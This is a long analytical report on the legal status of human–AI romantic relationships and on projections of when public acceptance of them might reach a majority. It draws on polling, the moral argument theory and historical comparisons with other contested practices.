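- **Mutual duties.** Spouses owe each other support, and a court can enforce some of what they owe. Nobody can sue Amer for abandoning Brad.

The last argument also rules out civil unions, since all the obligations would run in one direction. Cheong adds that civil unions have usually been temporary, either turning into marriage or disappearing once marriage became available. Allowing them for AI partners could therefore lead to AI marriage in small steps, without anyone deciding on it.

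Cheong prefers specific legal tools for specific needs. Brad could use a power of attorney, an advance directive for medical care and a trust for his nephew. The law would then carry out Brad's wishes without treating Amer as a partner. Cheong also points to Colorado's designated beneficiary agreements, which let two people pick from a list of rights such as hospital visits, inheritance and medical decision-making. These agreements are between humans, but they show that the law can grant benefits of marriage to people who aren't married.

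The argument about family ties is less convincing than some of the others. It describes what marriage often does, but registrars don't check for it, and two people with no living relatives can marry. Cheong replies that the couple still has friends and neighbours who expect them to look after each other. Someone with an AI partner can have such friends and neighbours too. Brad is isolated partly because he had cut off most of his family before he met Amer.

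The argument about the company is strong against existing products, as people who lost GPT-4o would probably agree. But it conflicts with Cheong's own assumptions of independence from the manufacturer and no access to the couple's records beyond what maintenance requires, which remove much of the danger. The warning about civil unions is also too broad. Cheong mentions that new civil unions in France now outnumber marriages each year, and they have survived alongside same-sex marriage.

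The hardest objection to answer is that marriage involves mutual duties. It gives people legal claims on each other, but a human spouse could not enforce any claim against an AI that owns nothing and cannot be sued. Legislators could give AI systems legal personhood and property, as companies have, but humans ultimately make a company's decisions. Cheong points out that AI systems with these rights would be economic actors whose interests might conflict with those of humans.

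### The case for autonomy

Supporters of recognition can start from the same-sex marriage ruling. The Supreme Court held there that choosing whom to marry is "inherent in the concept of individual autonomy". Kaarthika Thakker, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes a man called Travis who held a digital wedding with his AI companion, Lily Rose, and says that people like him have jobs, families and "very active lives". Thakker mostly asks questions instead of defending an answer, but they suggest an argument that runs roughly like this:

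1. The state does not ask whether a marriage is wise or useful. Adults may marry someone they barely know, someone who treats them badly, or someone who is dying.
2. Some benefits of marriage protect a person's own choices. Confidentiality lets people speak freely at home, and medical authority goes to whoever knows the patient best.
3. A person can have these interests whether or not the partner is conscious. Someone who has told an AI everything for thirty years has as much to lose from disclosure as someone who told a spouse.
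4. Recognising the relationship would take nothing from anyone else's marriage.
5. The state should therefore let competent adults choose an AI partner and have the protections that go with that choice.

The third step is the strongest. Cheong cites Sharon Kowalski, who suffered a severe brain injury in 1983. Kowalski had chosen Karen Thompson as her partner, but the law let her parents become her guardians and keep Thompson out of decisions about her care. Thompson spent nearly eight years winning guardianship. A user who deliberately gives an AI a say in their care, while of sound mind, could similarly complain that their choice was ignored if a hospital left every decision to a brother they hadn't spoken to in decades.

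But the argument doesn't extend to marriage. Its first step relies on cases in which two people choose each other, and the Supreme Court also referred to a "two-person union" in its reasoning. An AI built to be devoted to its owner has not chosen anything in that sense. Refusing to recognise the relationship is also quite different from banning it, because people can still have the relationship. Autonomy gives people a strong claim to be left alone and a fairly strong claim to privacy, but a weak claim to a legal status designed for two people with duties to each other.

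A power of attorney, one of Cheong's narrower tools, normally appoints a person, and Claggett said the Ohio bill was meant to stop an AI from holding one. Brad might therefore have to appoint a human and instruct them to consult Amer. That would work only if he knew someone he trusted, and many isolated people do not.

Confidentiality is easier to provide. Thakker notes that conversations with chatbots lack the protection given to conversations between spouses. Legislators could protect everyone's conversations with chatbots, with exceptions for serious crimes. The law would cover a man asking ChatGPT about a rash as well as a woman talking to her AI husband, so legislators could pass it without taking a view on AI romance.

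## What made acceptance rise, stall or fall

The practices compared so far differ in several ways that might explain why acceptance grew for some and not for others.

| Practice | Visible users | Whom critics say it harms | Organised advocates | Law | US acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interracial marriage | Yes | The couple's children | Civil rights movement | Legal everywhere from 1967 | Rose for six decades |
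| Same-sex marriage | Once gay people came out | Children, marriage itself | Gay rights groups | Legal everywhere from 2015 | Rose fast, has slipped since 2023 |
| Online dating | Couples who said how they met | Users who meet strangers | None, only companies | No change needed | Rose, then levelled off |
| Pornography | Hardly any | Performers, partners, children | Few | Legal for adults | Almost no net gain in fifteen years |
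| Polygamy | Mostly on television | Wives and children | Few | Still illegal | Rose to 23%, now 19% |
| Human cloning | None | The cloned child | None | Never legalised nationally | Barely moved |
| AI romance | Few | Users, partners, children | Online forums | New rules, mostly for minors | Too early to tell |

Campaigns and legal change seem less important than the cases of same-sex and interracial marriage alone would suggest. Online dating had no campaign and needed no new law, yet opinion of it improved about as fast as opinion of same-sex marriage. Interracial marriage had been legal nationwide for thirty years before Gallup found a majority in favour.

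The visibility of the people involved fits the outcomes better. All three practices that won majority acceptance produced couples whom relatives and colleagues could meet, whereas people mostly watch pornography alone and nobody has met a human clone. But visibility can't be enough on its own, because acceptance of births outside marriage fell in 2026 even though they had become more familiar. Visibility is also partly a result of acceptance, since people come forward when it is safer.

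The practices that gained acceptance also faced weak or fading claims that they caused harm. Anyone who knew an interracial or same-sex couple could see how their children were doing, and most people who met a stranger from a dating site came to no harm. Critics of pornography, however, can still point to exploited performers and unhappy spouses.

Seven practices are too few to distinguish between these explanations, especially when the practices that gained acceptance share several features. Researchers in Sweden have compared many more issues, and their theory quantifies the question of harm.

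### The moral argument theory

Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm devised the moral argument theory to explain why opinion on moral issues tends to become more liberal over time. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, give its four assumptions:

1. People regularly hear arguments about moral issues, from each other or from the media.
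2. Arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty matter to both liberals and conservatives. Arguments about things like purity, loyalty and authority matter mainly to conservatives.
3. People agree on which arguments can justify which opinion, even when they disagree about the opinion. One side of an issue is therefore easier to justify by harm, violence, fairness and liberty, and that side has the argument advantage.
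4. People are more likely to change their minds when they hear an argument of a kind that matters to them.

Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, tested the second and fourth assumptions on 375 Americans. Participants gave their opinions on nine issues before and after reading a short argument for one side. For example, one argument for banning pornography was that it is indecent and sinful, and another was that the business exploits women. Arguments about care and fairness persuaded both liberals and conservatives, but arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuaded only conservatives. Earlier experiments had produced mixed results, and this one can't show whether the changes lasted.

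The theory also has a mathematical model, which Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, describe. Let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion, *p* its share in the whole population, and *a* the size of the advantage, between 0 and 1. The constant *k* combines how often people hear an argument with how easily they give way. In each period:

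- change among liberals = k × [(1 − l) × p − (1 − a) × l × (1 − p)]
- change among conservatives = k × (p − c)

The first term for liberals counts those who adopt the advantaged opinion. The second counts those who abandon it, which fewer do when the advantage is larger. Conservatives switch equally readily in both directions, so they drift towards the population average. Liberals keep raising that average, and conservatives follow later.

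If the two groups start with equal support for the opinion, the advantaged opinion's log-odds rise at a rate of k × a × (the share of liberals). In the model, an issue with twice the advantage therefore moves twice as fast in log-odds, which is a reason to measure speed that way.

To measure the advantage, the researchers ask people a yes-or-no moral question. Respondents tick the arguments that support their own answer and then those they would expect from someone who gave the opposite answer. Each kind of argument scores 1 if the respondent ticks it and 0 if not:

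argument advantage of "yes" = (harm + violence + fairness + liberty for "yes") / 4 − (harm + violence + fairness + liberty for "no") / 4

Suppose a respondent thinks that fairness and harm can justify "yes" and that only liberty can justify "no". The advantage of "yes" is then 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The researchers average this advantage over all respondents to get the issue's score. Scores could range from −1 to 1, but across 27 American issues they ranged only from −0.24 to 0.28. Liberals' and conservatives' scores were closely correlated (0.92), so people don't seem to be just crediting their own side with better arguments.

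### How well the theory predicts

The main test used 44 years of American polling on 74 moral issues. Jansson and Strimling report that the argument advantage explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion changed. Later tests gave similar results. The correlation between advantage and speed was 0.61 across the 27 issues above (37% of the variation explained) and 0.79 across 35 policies in *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (62%).

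The 2025 study extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies and found a correlation of 0.63. Its main measure leaves out violence and uses graded ratings instead of ticks, so its scores are higher than the American ones. The table converts its rates of change from decades to years:

| Opinion | Argument advantage | Log-odds rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | 0.064 |
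| Immigrants should have citizens' rights | 0.47 | −0.024 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | 0.036 |
| Prostitution can be justified | 0.33 | 0.025 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | 0.053 |
| Adultery can be justified | 0.07 | −0.025 |

The theory fails most clearly on immigrants' rights. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people worried more about the consequences of immigration as the number of migrants grew, whereas the theory assumes that only arguments matter and that they stay the same. AI romance may not fit these assumptions either, because both the products and the number of users are changing quickly.

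Forecasting is a harder test than explaining old trends. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) tested predictions made in advance of the 2021 General Social Survey. The predictions got the direction of change right for 68% of the 60 questions the survey repeated. Extending past trends got 60% right, and guessing would get about 50%. The success rate rises to 76% without 14 questions related to the George Floyd protests and the attack on the Capitol, but the researchers decided to exclude these after seeing the results. The predictions were much worse for the size of the changes, explaining 13% of the variation in size.

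The longer tests have a hindsight problem because the researchers measured the arguments recently, after most of the change in opinion. Americans today may find it easy to justify same-sex marriage by fairness because its supporters spent decades making that case. In 1985, during the AIDS crisis, many might have seen harm as an argument against gay relationships. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages stay the same over time.

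A constant advantage also can't explain why Americans' disapproval of gay sex rose until about 1990 and then fell. So the theory is better at predicting which opinions will change over several decades than when they will start to change.

In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling argues that opinion on a pornography ban changes slowly because both sides have powerful arguments. This is a plausible explanation of why opinion on pornography has stalled. Opinion on same-sex marriage changed quickly because supporters argued from fairness, while opponents relied on authority and purity.

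### The argument advantage of AI romance

Nobody seems to have measured the argument advantage of AI romance. The figures below are invented to show how to calculate it for the opinion that it is acceptable for an adult to have an AI partner. Each percentage is the share of respondents who think that kind of argument could justify that side.

| Argument | If users seem fine: acceptable | Not acceptable | If users seem harmed: acceptable | Not acceptable |
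|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 40% | 30% | 10% | 80% |
| Violence | 5% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Fairness | 20% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Liberty | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Average | 31.25% | 18.75% | 23.75% | 31.25% |
| Advantage of "acceptable" | +0.125 | | −0.075 | |

The two scenarios differ only in the harm row, but that difference reverses the sign of the result. Liberty is a strong argument for accepting AI romance, since an adult's chats are nobody else's business. With these inputs, the other three rows favour acceptance by 40 points in total, so acceptance keeps the advantage unless harm counts against it by more than 40 points.

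Strimling and colleagues estimated in their forecasts that each 0.1 of advantage adds about 0.024 to the rate at which the log-odds of acceptance change. They don't give the time unit, but a year fits the size of their predictions. If the unit is a year, an advantage of 0.125 would raise the log-odds of acceptance by 0.030 a year, less than half the rate for same-sex marriage, and an advantage of −0.075 would lower them by 0.018 a year.

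The closest real figures on harm come from Pew's June 2026 survey, where 39% said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness and 19% said they do more to help. Putting those two numbers in the harm row gives an advantage of +0.05. These figures are a very rough substitute, since Pew did not ask about romance or arguments. Eriksson and colleagues consider advantages below 0.1 too small to reliably show which side is ahead. If AI romance falls in that range, the theory can't predict even the direction of change.

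The researchers needed only about a hundred people per question, so a pollster could get a real measurement for AI romance in an afternoon and repeat it every year. It would be worth asking separately about single and married users. A single person's relationship with an AI has no obvious victim apart from the user, but a married person's may hurt a spouse, which is the argument Jansson and Strimling used against affairs.

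The measurement would also show how much of the opposition rests on disgust. In the Oxford-led experiment on relational norms, Americans resisted love and sex with an AI even when it was superintelligent. The theory predicts that this objection will slowly lose ground if people hold it mainly because such relationships seem unnatural or degrading. An objection based on the expectation that users will get hurt could last as long as users do get hurt.

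### Can the theory explain the recent reversals?

The theory does not explain the recent fall in support for same-sex marriage. Support was 71% in 2022 and would have reached about 77% by 2026 if it had kept rising at its earlier log-odds rate, but Gallup found 65%.

The pattern by party is even harder to reconcile with the model. In Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2024), in *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions*, liberals move first and conservatives follow on a similar but later curve. As long as conservatives are less supportive than liberals, their support has to rise. In 2022 Republicans were far less supportive of same-sex marriage than Democrats, so they should have been catching up. Instead, their support fell by 18 points while Democrats' support did not change. Even if conservatives talked only to each other, the model would keep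 their opinion where it was, not lower it. (Party is an imperfect stand-in for ideology, but that is unlikely to account for so large a fall.)

Strimling and colleagues can partly explain the decline in support for same-sex marriage. They accept that events and statements by political leaders can shift opinion, but expect these effects to fade while arguments keep moving opinion in the same direction. If they are right, support should start rising again. Support for legal marijuana recovered after falling for more than a decade, so a few more years of decline would not refute the theory, but that also makes the theory hard to test.

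Two other explanations concern political leaders. University of Michigan Press' *A Decade Since The Remarkable Rise of Transgender Rights* (2025) cites the political scientist Benjamin Bishin and co-authors, who argue that political elites, not mass opinion, cause policy backlashes against sexual minorities. Their argument is about policy, but Republican voters may also have followed their leaders. In Rosenfeld's account of the 1992 Clinton campaign, leaders moved opinion toward acceptance.

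Andrew Flores, in PRRI's *Pride 2025* (2025), describes a "transference" of anti-transgender sentiment to other LGBTQ issues. This fits the timing in Gallup's polls, where the share of Republicans who consider changing one's gender morally acceptable began to fall before their support for same-sex marriage did. That share fell from 22% in 2021 to 5% in 2026.

Neither explanation covers the whole pullback, because acceptance of gambling and birth control also fell. Still, the reversals show that a good argument from fairness does not stop an opinion from losing support once a party turns against it. Acceptance of AI romance is probably more vulnerable, since its argument advantage is likely to be smaller. Politicians have so far talked mostly about children's use of chatbots, so neither party has a clear position on adult AI romance. If one party campaigned to restrict or defend it, opinion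 could split along party lines within a few years.

### Users who hide

Moral arguments can change opinion only if people hear them. Eriksson and colleagues found that liberals who discussed politics more were more likely to hold advantaged opinions. The effect was small (one standard deviation more discussion multiplied the odds by 1.13), and there was little among conservatives. People who hide an AI partner give their friends less reason to discuss the subject.

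The largest study of this secrecy is by Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Soulmates*, for the Institute for Family Studies and Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute. They surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. Of these, 15% said they often chatted with an AI that acts like a committed romantic partner. That group, about 365 people, answered questions about secrecy:

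- 30% said their human partner knew nothing about it, and another 25% said their partner knew only part of it.
- Among those hiding some of their use, 69% said it was important that their partner not find out its full extent.
- Of those who had not fully disclosed it, 52% expected their partner to disapprove and 34% thought telling them would damage the relationship.
- 42% said that hiding it took little or no effort.

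The 15% figure in *Secret Soulmates* is probably too high. The paper cites a Gallup survey in which 10% of people aged 18 to 28 had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month. People of that age are roughly a sixth of adults, so those users would make up about 1.7% of all adults, which is easier to reconcile with other data. The *Secret Soulmates* sample came from an opt-in panel, and 15% of it identified as completely or mostly homosexual, far more than in most surveys of young adults. Some respondents may have answered carelessly. The study's sponsors also promote marriage and call AI romance "counterfeit". Even if the number of users is inflated, it seems safe to conclude that many of them hide their use.

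In the same survey, a rare American measure of acceptance, 37% of respondents said using a romantic AI companion while married was acceptable, and 32% were neutral. The 37% is higher than the 17% in CIP's worldwide sample, even though this question was about married people. But the respondents were young, and many were users themselves. If every regular user said it was acceptable, about 26% of everyone else did too.

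Interview studies suggest some reasons why people stay silent, though they rarely measure shame directly. For *'My Dataset of Love'*, Wang, Pang and Hui (2025) interviewed 23 people, 12 of them in AI romances, and analysed nearly 61,000 comments from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu (rednote). They found that users confided readily in their companions, without the stigma they might face from people. In *Secret Soulmates*, most regular users also found it easier to discuss their feelings with the AI than with real people (68% in the report's summary, 88% in its main text). Fear of judgement may therefore make a chatbot more attractive, and when users then keep the relationship secret, other people's prejudices go unchallenged.

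Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, studied 16 people who had AI romances as young adults. To build trust, they interviewed participants before asking for screenshots of their chats, and 13 agreed to share some. But people who are deeply ashamed are unlikely to volunteer for an interview, so studies like this one probably underestimate shame.

Some users are very public about their AI partners. Lisa, a Chinese influencer in love with the ChatGPT persona DAN, had over 933,000 followers. She introduced DAN to her mother, who praised him for "looking after my daughter". One mother's reaction in an influencer's post is weak evidence, but it shows that a parent can respond warmly to an AI partner.

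Less famous users may also be visible to their friends. Chen and Hiniker cite a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology in which about one in five American high school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. In 1985, a similar share of Americans said they had a gay friend or acquaintance. Today's teenagers may be at the start of a rise in contact like the one that followed, though nobody has shown that knowing someone with an AI partner makes people more accepting.

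### How silence distorts what people believe about others

When people with one opinion speak up more than people with another, people misjudge how common each opinion is. Suppose 30% of a town accept AI romance, 30% object and 40% don't care. If half of the objectors mention their view but only a tenth of the accepters do, 15% of the town will voice an objection and 3% will voice acceptance. Five out of six opinions people hear will be hostile, although the two sides are equal in size. Accepters will then think they are a small minority and speak up even less.

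It is not clear that this has happened with AI romance. In *Secret Soulmates*, half of regular users thought their partner would react positively if they found out about their use, and 16% expected a neutral reaction, which leaves about a third who expected a negative one. In the whole sample, 31% objected to using a romantic AI companion while married. On average, users' expectations roughly match what young people with partners say, and there is no sign in the survey that users overestimate disapproval. The comparison is indirect because nobody asked the users' own partners, and people may judge their own spouse more harshly than married people in general.

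The best way to find out whether people underestimate how many others accept AI romance would be to ask a national sample whether they accept it themselves and what share of other people they think do. If their guesses were much too low, publishing the true figure could weaken the norm against it. Accurate guesses would mean there was no hidden tolerance to reveal, and more openness could even strengthen disapproval.

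### Thresholds and sudden change

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how a small difference between two groups can lead to very different outcomes. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. Suppose 100 employees at a company secretly have AI partners. One would tell colleagues even if nobody else had, another would once one person had, a third once two had, and so on up to someone who would wait for the other 99. The first disclosure prompts the second, which prompts the third, until all 100 have told their colleagues.

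If one person's threshold were two instead of one, the first employee would still come out, but nobody else would be willing to be second, so the other 99 would stay silent. A survey of employees' opinions would not reveal this difference between the two companies. A forecaster could therefore measure private opinion very accurately and still fail to predict when people will start to be open about it.

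In 2018 Damon Centola and colleagues tested a related idea, that a committed minority can overturn an established convention. They put 194 people into ten online groups and paid them to agree on a name for a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began insisting on a different one. Most of the others generally switched when confederates made up about 25% of the group or more, but the old name survived when there were fewer.

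The experiment does not show that AI romance will become normal once a quarter of people accept it. Participants had no reason to prefer one name over another, and they earned money by matching their partner's choice. Someone who thinks AI romance harms people has a reason to hold out and gains little by agreeing with a stranger. The confederates also never wavered or hid their choice, whereas many people with AI partners hide the relationship, and most people who accept AI romance presumably don't care enough to argue for it. Finally, the 25% threshold depends on the setting. In the researchers' model, it changes with how many past interactions people remember.

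The historical polls don't show a jump at 25% either. Approval of interracial marriage rose fairly steadily through that level, acceptance of polygamy stopped just below it, and acceptance of pornography has been above it since at least 2011 without reaching a majority. This is a good reason to leave a 25% tipping point out of a forecast of acceptance, although it is not a strict test, since people who accept something are not a committed minority.

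Threshold models are more useful for predicting what people do in public, such as telling friends or family about an AI partner. These behaviours could change within a year or two even if private opinion moved slowly. Poll results might then also jump a little, because some people who had been giving the respectable answer would start giving their real one.

### Influences peculiar to AI

Some possible causes of change have no close parallel in the earlier cases, such as whether people believe an AI partner has feelings. Some users do believe this. Four of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants made remarks suggesting that their companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife. A married woman interviewed by Wang and colleagues believed her companion had a soul. But other users love a companion they are sure feels nothing, so AI romance doesn't require this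 belief.

There is no evidence on whether this belief makes outsiders more accepting, and it could make them more or less so. If people think an AI can love its user back, the relationship looks less like self-deception, but whether the AI can refuse also starts to matter. In the theory's terms, both sides would gain new arguments based on harm and fairness.

Loneliness affects how people judge AI companions. CIP's respondents were about three times as likely to accept them for lonely people as to accept AI romantic partners. Lack of support from other people was one of the main reasons Chen and Hiniker's participants gave for starting to use AI companions. However, no study has shown that acceptance of AI romance rises as loneliness rises. Loneliness is also a weaker justification for people who already have a partner. In *Secret Soulmates*, 17% of married respondents chatted often with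 a romantic AI, compared with 13% of those who were only dating. If people come to picture the typical user as a married man, sympathy for lonely users will do less to raise acceptance.

Acceptance may depend more on whether AI companions visibly help. Chen and Hiniker's participants reported better wellbeing and new social skills, but some compared the relationship to a drug they couldn't quit and lost interest in dating people. In *Secret Soulmates*, heavy users had 36% higher odds of being highly satisfied with their human relationship, yet were less likely to call it stable. The survey can't show whether heavy use came before or after these differences. Friends who watch such a relationship could reasonably disagree about whether the AI helps.

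Better voices and bodies might make it easier for other people to meet someone's AI partner. Pang and colleagues mention a Spanish-Dutch artist who married a hologram in 2024 after five years together, and a Japanese man who married one in 2018 and later had trouble communicating with it because of software updates. No published poll compares acceptance of a text chatbot with acceptance of the same companion in a lifelike body. A body could also lower acceptance, since people often find machines that look almost human unsettling.

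Publicised deaths are the influence most likely to reduce acceptance. In March 2023, a Belgian man killed himself after six weeks of growing dependence on a chatbot on the Chai app. The deaths of Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine followed, and both led to lawsuits or new laws. People can cite such deaths as evidence of harm, and in the invented example, arguments about harm were enough to turn the advantage against AI romance.

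No published survey measured acceptance before and after any of these deaths, so their effect on public opinion is unknown. Strimling and colleagues would expect the effect of a single event to fade. But if new deaths kept appearing in the news, people would keep hearing the argument from harm, and the effect might last.

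## A projection from the historical rates

Simple arithmetic gives the year in which acceptance of AI romance would reach 50% if it rose as fast as acceptance of one of the earlier practices did. Nobody has measured how fast acceptance of AI romance is changing, so every rate comes from another practice, and the result is an illustration rather than a forecast.

The starting share is 17%, from the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*. That figure covers people in 70 countries, while the historical rates cover Americans, so the projected dates don't strictly apply to either group.

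### The calculation

With the rate for same-sex marriage, it goes like this:

1. If 17% accept AI romance, the odds are 0.17/0.83, or 0.205, and their natural logarithm is −1.59.
2. At 50% the odds are 1 and the logarithm is 0, so the log-odds have to rise by 1.59.
3. Support for same-sex marriage went from 27% in 1996 (log-odds −0.99) to 71% in 2022 (0.90). That is a rise of 1.89 in 26 years, or 0.073 a year.
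4. Dividing 1.59 by 0.073 gives 22 years. Counting from 2025, when CIP ran its surveys, acceptance would reach 50% in 2047.

The table repeats this for the other practices, and then again in percentage points.

| Rate taken from | Log-odds per year | Years to 50% | Share in 2040 | Points per year | Years to 50% | Share in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interracial marriage, 1958–2021 | 0.094 | 17 | 46% | 1.43 | 23 | 38% |
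| Same-sex marriage, 1996–2022 | 0.073 | 22 | 38% | 1.69 | 20 | 42% |
| Polygamy, 2011–2026 | 0.043 | 37 | 28% | 0.53 | 62 | 25% |
| Human cloning, 2001–2026 | 0.011 | Over 100 | 19% | 0.08 | Over 100 | 18% |
| Pornography, 2011–2026 | 0.003 | Over 100 | 18% | 0.07 | Over 100 | 18% |

The last two rates come from net changes of two points and one point, which sampling error could easily produce. At those rates, AI romance would in effect never become acceptable to most people. The polygamy row starts in 2011 because Gallup changed the question's wording that year. Starting in 2003 would give a projection of 32 years using log-odds and 63 years using percentage points.

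Online dating is not in the table because Pew asked in 2005, 2013 and 2015 whether it is "a good way to meet people", which is a judgement of usefulness. Someone can think AI romance is useless and still see nothing wrong with it. If online dating were included, its rate of 0.076 would give a projection of 21 years.

None of these rates produces a majority by 2040. Reaching one would require a rise of 0.106 a year in log-odds, or 2.2 percentage points a year, and no practice in the table moved that fast over its whole series.

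### Points or log-odds

The choice of scale hardly changes the projection based on same-sex marriage, which is 22 years in log-odds and 20 on the other scale. The projection based on polygamy goes from 37 years in log-odds to 62. That 25-year difference is larger than the 15-year difference between the two cases in log-odds, so the choice of scale can matter more than the choice of case.

The two scales give different long-run projections for polygamy because its acceptance has never been above 23%, so nobody has observed how fast it changes near 50%. Projecting in points assumes that acceptance would keep gaining about half a point a year, while projecting in log-odds assumes that it would speed up to about one point a year near 50%. But the two scales give similar projections for 2040 (28% and 25%), because neither has moved far from the starting point by then.

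Approval of interracial marriage is the only one of these series that runs from almost nobody to almost everybody, and it rose more steadily in percentage points than in log-odds. Gallup's *In U.S., 87% Approve of Black-White Marriage, vs. 4% in 1958* describes the rise as generally linear. Gallup measured approval at 4% in 1958, 20% in 1968 and 36% in 1978, a rise of 16 points in each decade. In log-odds, the pace fell from 0.18 a year in the first decade to 0.08 in the second and 0.06 between 1978 and 1997.

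This makes the 17-year figure in the first row look too short. At the average rate of 0.094, approval of interracial marriage itself would have risen from 20% to 50% in 15 years. It took between 22 and 29 years, since approval passed 50% at some point in the 1990s. The rate for 1968 to 1997, when approval was in the range that matters here, was 0.068. At that rate, AI romance would reach 50% in 23 years, the same as the projection in points.

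One reason to use log-odds is that a straight-line projection in percentage points eventually passes 100%. Strimling and colleagues also tested log-odds projections on 63 American moral opinions. They extended each opinion's past trend from 2010 to 2018 and compared the result with a forecast of no change. The typical error (root mean square) was 5.3 points for the trends and 6.7 for no change. Past trends therefore improved the forecasts, but only modestly, and the test did not include straight-line projections in points.

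That test was also much easier than this forecast. The researchers extended each opinion's own trend, often over decades of data, but opinion on AI romance has no trend yet. Borrowing one from same-sex marriage adds the risk that the two have nothing in common, and no one has tested how large that error usually is.

### Where acceptance starts

The next table keeps the same-sex marriage rate and varies the share who accept AI romance in 2025.

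| Starting share | Years to 50%, log-odds | Years to 50%, points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 24 |
| 17% | 22 | 20 |
| 20% | 19 | 18 |
| 30% | 12 | 12 |

Sampling error in a survey of about a thousand people changes the 22-year estimate only to between 20 and 24 years. The estimate depends more on whom the survey describes. American acceptance is plausibly between 15% and 35%. If it rises at the same rate as acceptance of same-sex marriage did, the estimate is 24 years starting from 15% and about 9 years starting from 35%. One decent national poll would narrow this range more than any further work on the historical series.

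A worldwide average can also hide large regional differences. When CIP asked about AI's social impact on personal relationships, agreement ranged from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, even though the regional samples must have been small.

Pairing the worldwide starting share with worldwide rates would reduce the mismatch. In the data that Strimling and colleagues collected from 94 societies, the view that homosexuality can be justified gained 0.064 a year in log-odds, which gives 25 years. Acceptance of prostitution gained 0.025 a year, which gives 63 years. The worldwide rate for homosexuality is close to the American rate for same-sex marriage, so using American rates may not distort the average much, but the projection could still be badly wrong for a particular country. The same researchers found that arguments about harm,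 fairness and liberty had more effect on norms in societies that rely on them more.

### When the trend turns round

The same-sex marriage series in the main table stops in 2022, at its peak. Extending it to May 2026, when Gallup found 65% support, lowers the rate from 0.073 to 0.054 and raises the projection for AI romance from 22 years to about 30. The polygamy rate is even more sensitive to the end date. Measured from 2011 to its peak in 2022, it gives a projection of 20 years, which rises to 37 when four more polls are included.

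Support for same-sex marriage fell from 71% to 65%, a rate of 0.069 a year in log-odds, which is almost exactly as fast as the earlier rise. The decline is probably real, but given sampling error, its speed could be anywhere from close to zero to about 0.13 a year.

A temporary reversal would delay majority acceptance of AI romance by longer than the reversal itself lasts. Suppose acceptance rose at 0.073 a year, fell at 0.069 a year for four years, and then resumed its rise. It would need nearly four more years to return to its earlier level, so majority acceptance would come about eight years later, in 2055 instead of 2047.

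### Which cases belong in the table

The fairest way to choose a forecast's reference class, the set of past cases that guides it, is by a rule that ignores how the cases turned out. People asked to name a norm that changed will probably think of same-sex or interracial marriage. They remember these cases because the change was large, so a projection based on them assumes much of what it is meant to estimate.

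Gallup's list of moral questions comes close to such a rule. The seven practices that started below one-third had a median log-odds rate of about 0.010 a year from the first reading to the latest. At that rate, AI romance would reach 50% in roughly 150 years. Even at the rate of polygamy, the fastest of the seven, it would take 32 years (using the full series from 2003). The General Social Survey, which has many more questions, gives similar results. Rosenfeld's median question moved 0.24 points a year, a rate at which AI romance would need about 140 years, and some questions moved towards less acceptance. Only one question in twenty moved fast enough to bring AI romance to 50% in 34 years or less.

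None of the seven has reached a majority, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each had independently had a 35% chance of reaching one, all seven would still have failed about one time in twenty. Their chances are also not independent, since the same national mood affects them all.

These broader classes may also underestimate how fast opinion will change. Most of their questions concern practices that people had argued about for generations before pollsters asked about them, and opinion of something new may be easier to change. At the rate from the sex-robot polls, 2.5 points a year, acceptance of AI romance would reach 50% in 13 years, though the polls' sampling error allows anything from 8 to about 40 years.

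A rise in acceptance that has already started is weaker evidence of further change than it looks. In 2015, Gallup reported significant gains in acceptance of polygamy (to 16%) and human cloning (to 15%), and The Washington Times (2015) suggested that they "could be the next in line for change". Extending their trends in log-odds from the first readings would have given 31% for polygamy and 26% for cloning by 2026. The actual figures were 19% for polygamy and, in Gallup's latest poll, 9% for cloning. Acceptance of cloning had more than doubled in the fourteen years to 2015, but it has since fallen most of the way back.

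So the same-sex marriage row describes what happens if AI romance turns out to be one of the rare fast cases. There are reasons beyond the arithmetic to think it might be, such as the strength of the liberty argument.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

**Cohort replacement.** Generational change sets a minimum speed, which depends on how much acceptance differs between younger and older adults. Nobody has properly measured that gap for AI romance. In the six-country poll reported by GMA Network, 48% of the youngest adults and about a quarter of those aged 55 and over expected AI intimacy companions to make people happier. If acceptance differed by the same 23 points, and the gap reflected when people were born rather than their current age, replacement would add about 0.4 points a year. Acceptance would then reach a majority in about 85 years, even if no adult changed their mind.

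But the floor might not exist, because young Americans judge AI romance more harshly than their elders on several measures. Gallup found a similar pattern for pornography in 2025, when adults under 35 had become less accepting of it than middle-aged people. If AI romance follows that pattern, generational replacement could hold acceptance down.

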